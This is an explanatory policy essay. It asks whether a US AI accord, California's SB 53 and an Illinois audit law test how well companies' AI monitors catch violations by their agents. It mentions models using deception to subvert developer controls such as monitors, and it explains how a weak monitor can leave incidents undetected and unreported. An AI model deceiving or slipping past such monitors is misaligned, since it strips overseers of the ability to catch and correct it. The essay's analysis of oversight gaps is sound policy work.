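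The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors meet its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible, though he thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's own promise.

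None of these measures, as the sources above describe them, sets a specific test for AI used as a monitor. SB 53 comes closest, in two indirect ways. First, it makes a developer's own framework binding, so a company that promises in its framework to have AI check all its agents' work can be fined if it doesn't. The risk of a fine makes the promise more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the promise out.

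Second, a developer must report to the state when a model uses deception to subvert the developer's controls, which could include a monitor. Behavior in tests designed to provoke such deception doesn't count. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer whose monitor misses it has nothing to report. A state official who compared two developers by how many reports they filed could easily mistake the one with the weaker monitor for the safer one.

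The Illinois audit may not expose a weak monitor. It checks whether a developer complies with the law, which requires the developer to publish a description of how it uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. A developer might pass by publishing and following that description, even if its monitor caught few violations. The developer also hires the auditor, an arrangement that made auditors of the factories in Gujarat more likely to file false reports.

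The standards due in January could fill part of this gap by requiring each company to let an outsider measure how much of its agents' work the monitor reads, how many planted violations it flags and how quickly a person sees the alerts. If the standards require only that a company have a monitoring system, all six companies could comply without anyone finding out how well their systems work.
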